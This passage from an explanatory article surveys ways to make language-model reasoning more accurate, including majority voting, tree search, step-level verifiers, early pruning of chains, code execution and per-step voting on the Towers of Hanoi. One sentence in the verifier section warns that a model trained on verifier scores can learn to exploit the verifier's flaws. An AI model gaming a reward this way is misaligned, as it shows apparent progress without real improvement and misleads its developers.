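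The arithmetic above explains most of this. These models favored a wrong answer on most questions, so voting pushed their small chances of success towards zero, though a few large gains outweighed the many losses. The result is a reason for caution about voting on hard questions more than about voting in general. Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. Even on the questions where the chains agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

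Reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to match, but it also makes them less common. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. With thinking on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, leaving fewer errors for voting to correct.

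The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500. Across the eight models in the study, voting over eight samples captured about a quarter of the possible improvement whether or not the models reasoned. Althoubi also tested seven ways of weighting votes by signs of confidence. None reliably beat a plain vote on any combination of model and benchmark.

### Going back to an earlier branch

With voting, each chain still builds on its own mistakes. Tree search lets a program abandon a partial solution and continue from another. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested this with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

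The search went through three rounds, one for each equation:

1. GPT-4 proposed possible next equations for every partial solution still in play.
2. It rated each result "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" according to whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, and did so three times.
3. The program kept the five best partial solutions and discarded the rest.

The search solved 74 of 100 fairly hard games of 24. A single chain of thought solved 4%, and a vote over 100 chains solved 9%. About 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after their first equation, which left no correct way to make 24. The search solved only 45% when it kept one partial solution per round.

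For small crosswords, the researchers used a depth-first search. The program followed the most promising word until GPT-4 judged that some remaining clue had no possible answer, then went back one word and tried the next candidate. The search got 60% of words right, but only 20% when it couldn't go back. Its weak point was GPT-4's judgment, because mistakes such as taking the obsolete word "agend" for a typo could eliminate a correct solution.

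These results are now mainly of historical interest. The gains were small on tasks where GPT-4 already did well (on GSM8K, 90% against 86% for a chain of thought), and reasoning models often drop an approach and try another within one chain.

### Scoring every step

A verifier can judge the steps instead. This lowers the chance that a wrong step goes unnoticed, an effect the compounding argument leaves out. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a verifier on 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 model-written solutions (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers mostly chose wrong solutions for labeling that the current verifier rated highly, since these showed where it was mistaken.

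The training used labels only up to the first wrong step, so nobody had to label steps that inherit an error.

The verifier estimates the probability $p_t$ that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

The solution's score is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct, which is the compounding formula with a separate error rate for each step. If the verifier assigns 0.2 to the incorrect step "23 × 12 = 266" and 0.95 to each of the next two, the solution scores 0.18. With 0.95 for all three steps, it would score 0.86.

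Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked the one their step verifier scored highest, solving 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from newly released science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the same method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained using only final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The step verifier scored solutions only after they were complete, so it could reject a wrong chain but couldn't stop an error from spreading within it.

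Verifiers also make mistakes of their own. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes accepting wrong reasoning from rejecting right reasoning, and a developer who reduces one may increase the other. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of finding the first error in a solution, found that trained step verifiers usually did worse than general models prompted to criticize the solution, and struggled more with hard mathematics. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists scores on this test, out of 100:

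| Model | School problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad-level problems (OmniMath) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B, a trained step verifier | 47.9 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a trained step verifier | 82.4 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, a reasoning model, prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 |

When developers use a verifier's scores as a training reward, a model can learn to exploit the verifier's flaws without reasoning any better, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns. Human labels are expensive, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids them by rewarding a model only for judging correctly whether a whole solution is right. This also improves the model's ability to check individual steps.

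### Dropping weak chains early

A step verifier can save computation if it scores chains before they are finished. Liao and colleagues found that a chain's first step is a fairly good guide to its outcome. They had reasoning models write the first 512 tokens of 64 chains, used a verifier to score these beginnings, and had the models continue only the best 16. The final answer was the most common one among those 16 chains.

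Across four models and four sets of hard questions, this method used 28% or 29% of the tokens needed for 64 full chains, with about the same accuracy. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.9%. Chain beginnings of only 256 tokens worked less well, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge.

The saving of just over 70% is relative to completing all 64 chains. Completing 16 and abandoning 48 early still takes about as much computation as 18 ordinary chains. But the method does get around the limits of most openly available step verifiers, which can process only about 4,000 tokens, far fewer than a long chain contains.

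### Letting a program calculate

In the compounding argument, every step has the same error rate, but a computer can bring the rate for arithmetic close to zero. For the pens problem, a model could write `(23 * 12 - 100) // 8` and have a Python interpreter return 22. The model doesn't write the product of 23 and 12 itself, so it can't write 266 instead of 276 by accident.

The model still has to write the right program. If it adds the 100 pens instead of subtracting them, the computer will add them correctly and still return the wrong answer. Running code therefore helps most when the numbers are large, as Sprague and colleagues found, and can't correct a wrong answer from a chain whose equations are all true.

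### Voting on every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) accepted the compounding formula and made $e$ extremely small. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

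The system used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next call. No call included the full history, so earlier text couldn't distract the model.

For each move, the program collected replies until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a reply is right with probability $p$ and all wrong replies agree, which is the worst case, the vote is right with probability

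$$p_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Required lead $k$ | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

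Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without error. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

Each step has to be small enough that the model is likely to get it right and no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If one call made 10,000 moves at the same error rate, about one reply in 22,000 would be entirely right. The answers also have to be easy to compare. The program didn't have the correct move, but it could check whether two replies matched exactly.

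It also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate rose to about 10% in very long replies. Bad replies also tended to occur on the same moves, which breaks the assumption that errors are independent. Discarding the long and badly formatted replies made it less common for the first two votes on a move to both be wrong, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

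The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step had the same form, and a few lines of code could have solved it. In most real tasks, somebody first has to work out how to divide the work into steps, and voting on each step can't correct a bad plan.

### What the extra attempts cost

The table gives rough costs from these experiments. A chain here means one ordinary attempt by the same model.

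| Method | Example | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | PaLM on GSM8K | 40 chains |
| Tree search | GPT-4 on the Game of 24 | the output of about 80 chains |
| Step verifier | the newly released exams | 100 chains, plus scoring each one |
| Early pruning | Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 | about 18 chains |
| Vote on every step | Towers of Hanoi | at least three short calls per move |

Two methods that generate the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time. The chains in a vote can run simultaneously, whereas tree search has to finish each round before starting the next.

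Several quick attempts can sometimes replace one long chain. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight attempts without reasoning to one with reasoning on three sets of programming problems. The tests supplied with each problem were used to choose among the attempts. On one set, the eight attempts scored within 0.2 points of the single reasoning attempt and took less than half the time and energy. On another, the single reasoning attempt was faster and scored 1.3 points higher. On the third, the eight attempts scored 1.3 points higher and took similar time and energy. These savings depend on having a test that can detect a bad answer, as do those from moving to a higher effort level only after a failure.

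### What outside checks add to a reasoning model

Within one long chain, reasoning models already recheck calculations, abandon approaches and sometimes solve a problem a second way. With access to a Python interpreter, they can also run code partway through and continue from its output.

A model can't make an independent second attempt inside the same chain, because the first attempt is part of the input to the second. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that separate attempts gave better results in mathematics and programming than attempts written one after another. This appeared to be mainly because the successive attempts explored fewer different solutions.

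Ma and Zhang (2026) provide the clearest recent measurement of what further checking adds, in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*. They gave 150 competition problems to three open reasoning models and took a vote over 16 chains. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared in at least one of the 16 chains 87.7% of the time, so a perfect judge choosing among those answers could have gained only about nine percentage points. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was usually missing from all 16 chains.

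They then collected eight more attempts and replaced the original answer if enough of the new ones agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything. It worked better to have the model write programs and a computer run them. When at least six of the eight had to agree, this corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. When five were enough, it corrected 2.8 and made 0.7 right answers wrong. The study doesn't show whether the improvement came from running the code or from the model approaching the problem differently when it wrote a program.

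Help from a more accurate model corrected up to 9 answers per 100, but the combination was no better than the more accurate model alone, even when that model's answer was chosen by a vote among only eight chains.

Nitarach reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 contest with 50 olympiad-level problems and a five-hour limit. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 39.3 problems on average when its answers were chosen by a vote over eight attempts, and it could run Python during each attempt. Assigning different strategies to different attempts brought no reliable gain. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31.0 problems with eight attempts but 26 with 32 attempts, because each attempt then had less time.

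The contest organizers found that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of the problems at least once in 20 attempts. Nitarach attributes the gap to right answers that lost the vote, although part of it must come from comparing 20 attempts with eight. Better selection could recover some of those answers. *V1* (2026) improved accuracy by up to 10% by having models compare solutions in pairs instead of grading each one alone. In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) had a model write several solutions in parallel, then check and revise each one, and picked the solution that passed the most checks. In preliminary experiments, running the code against tests improved the results further.
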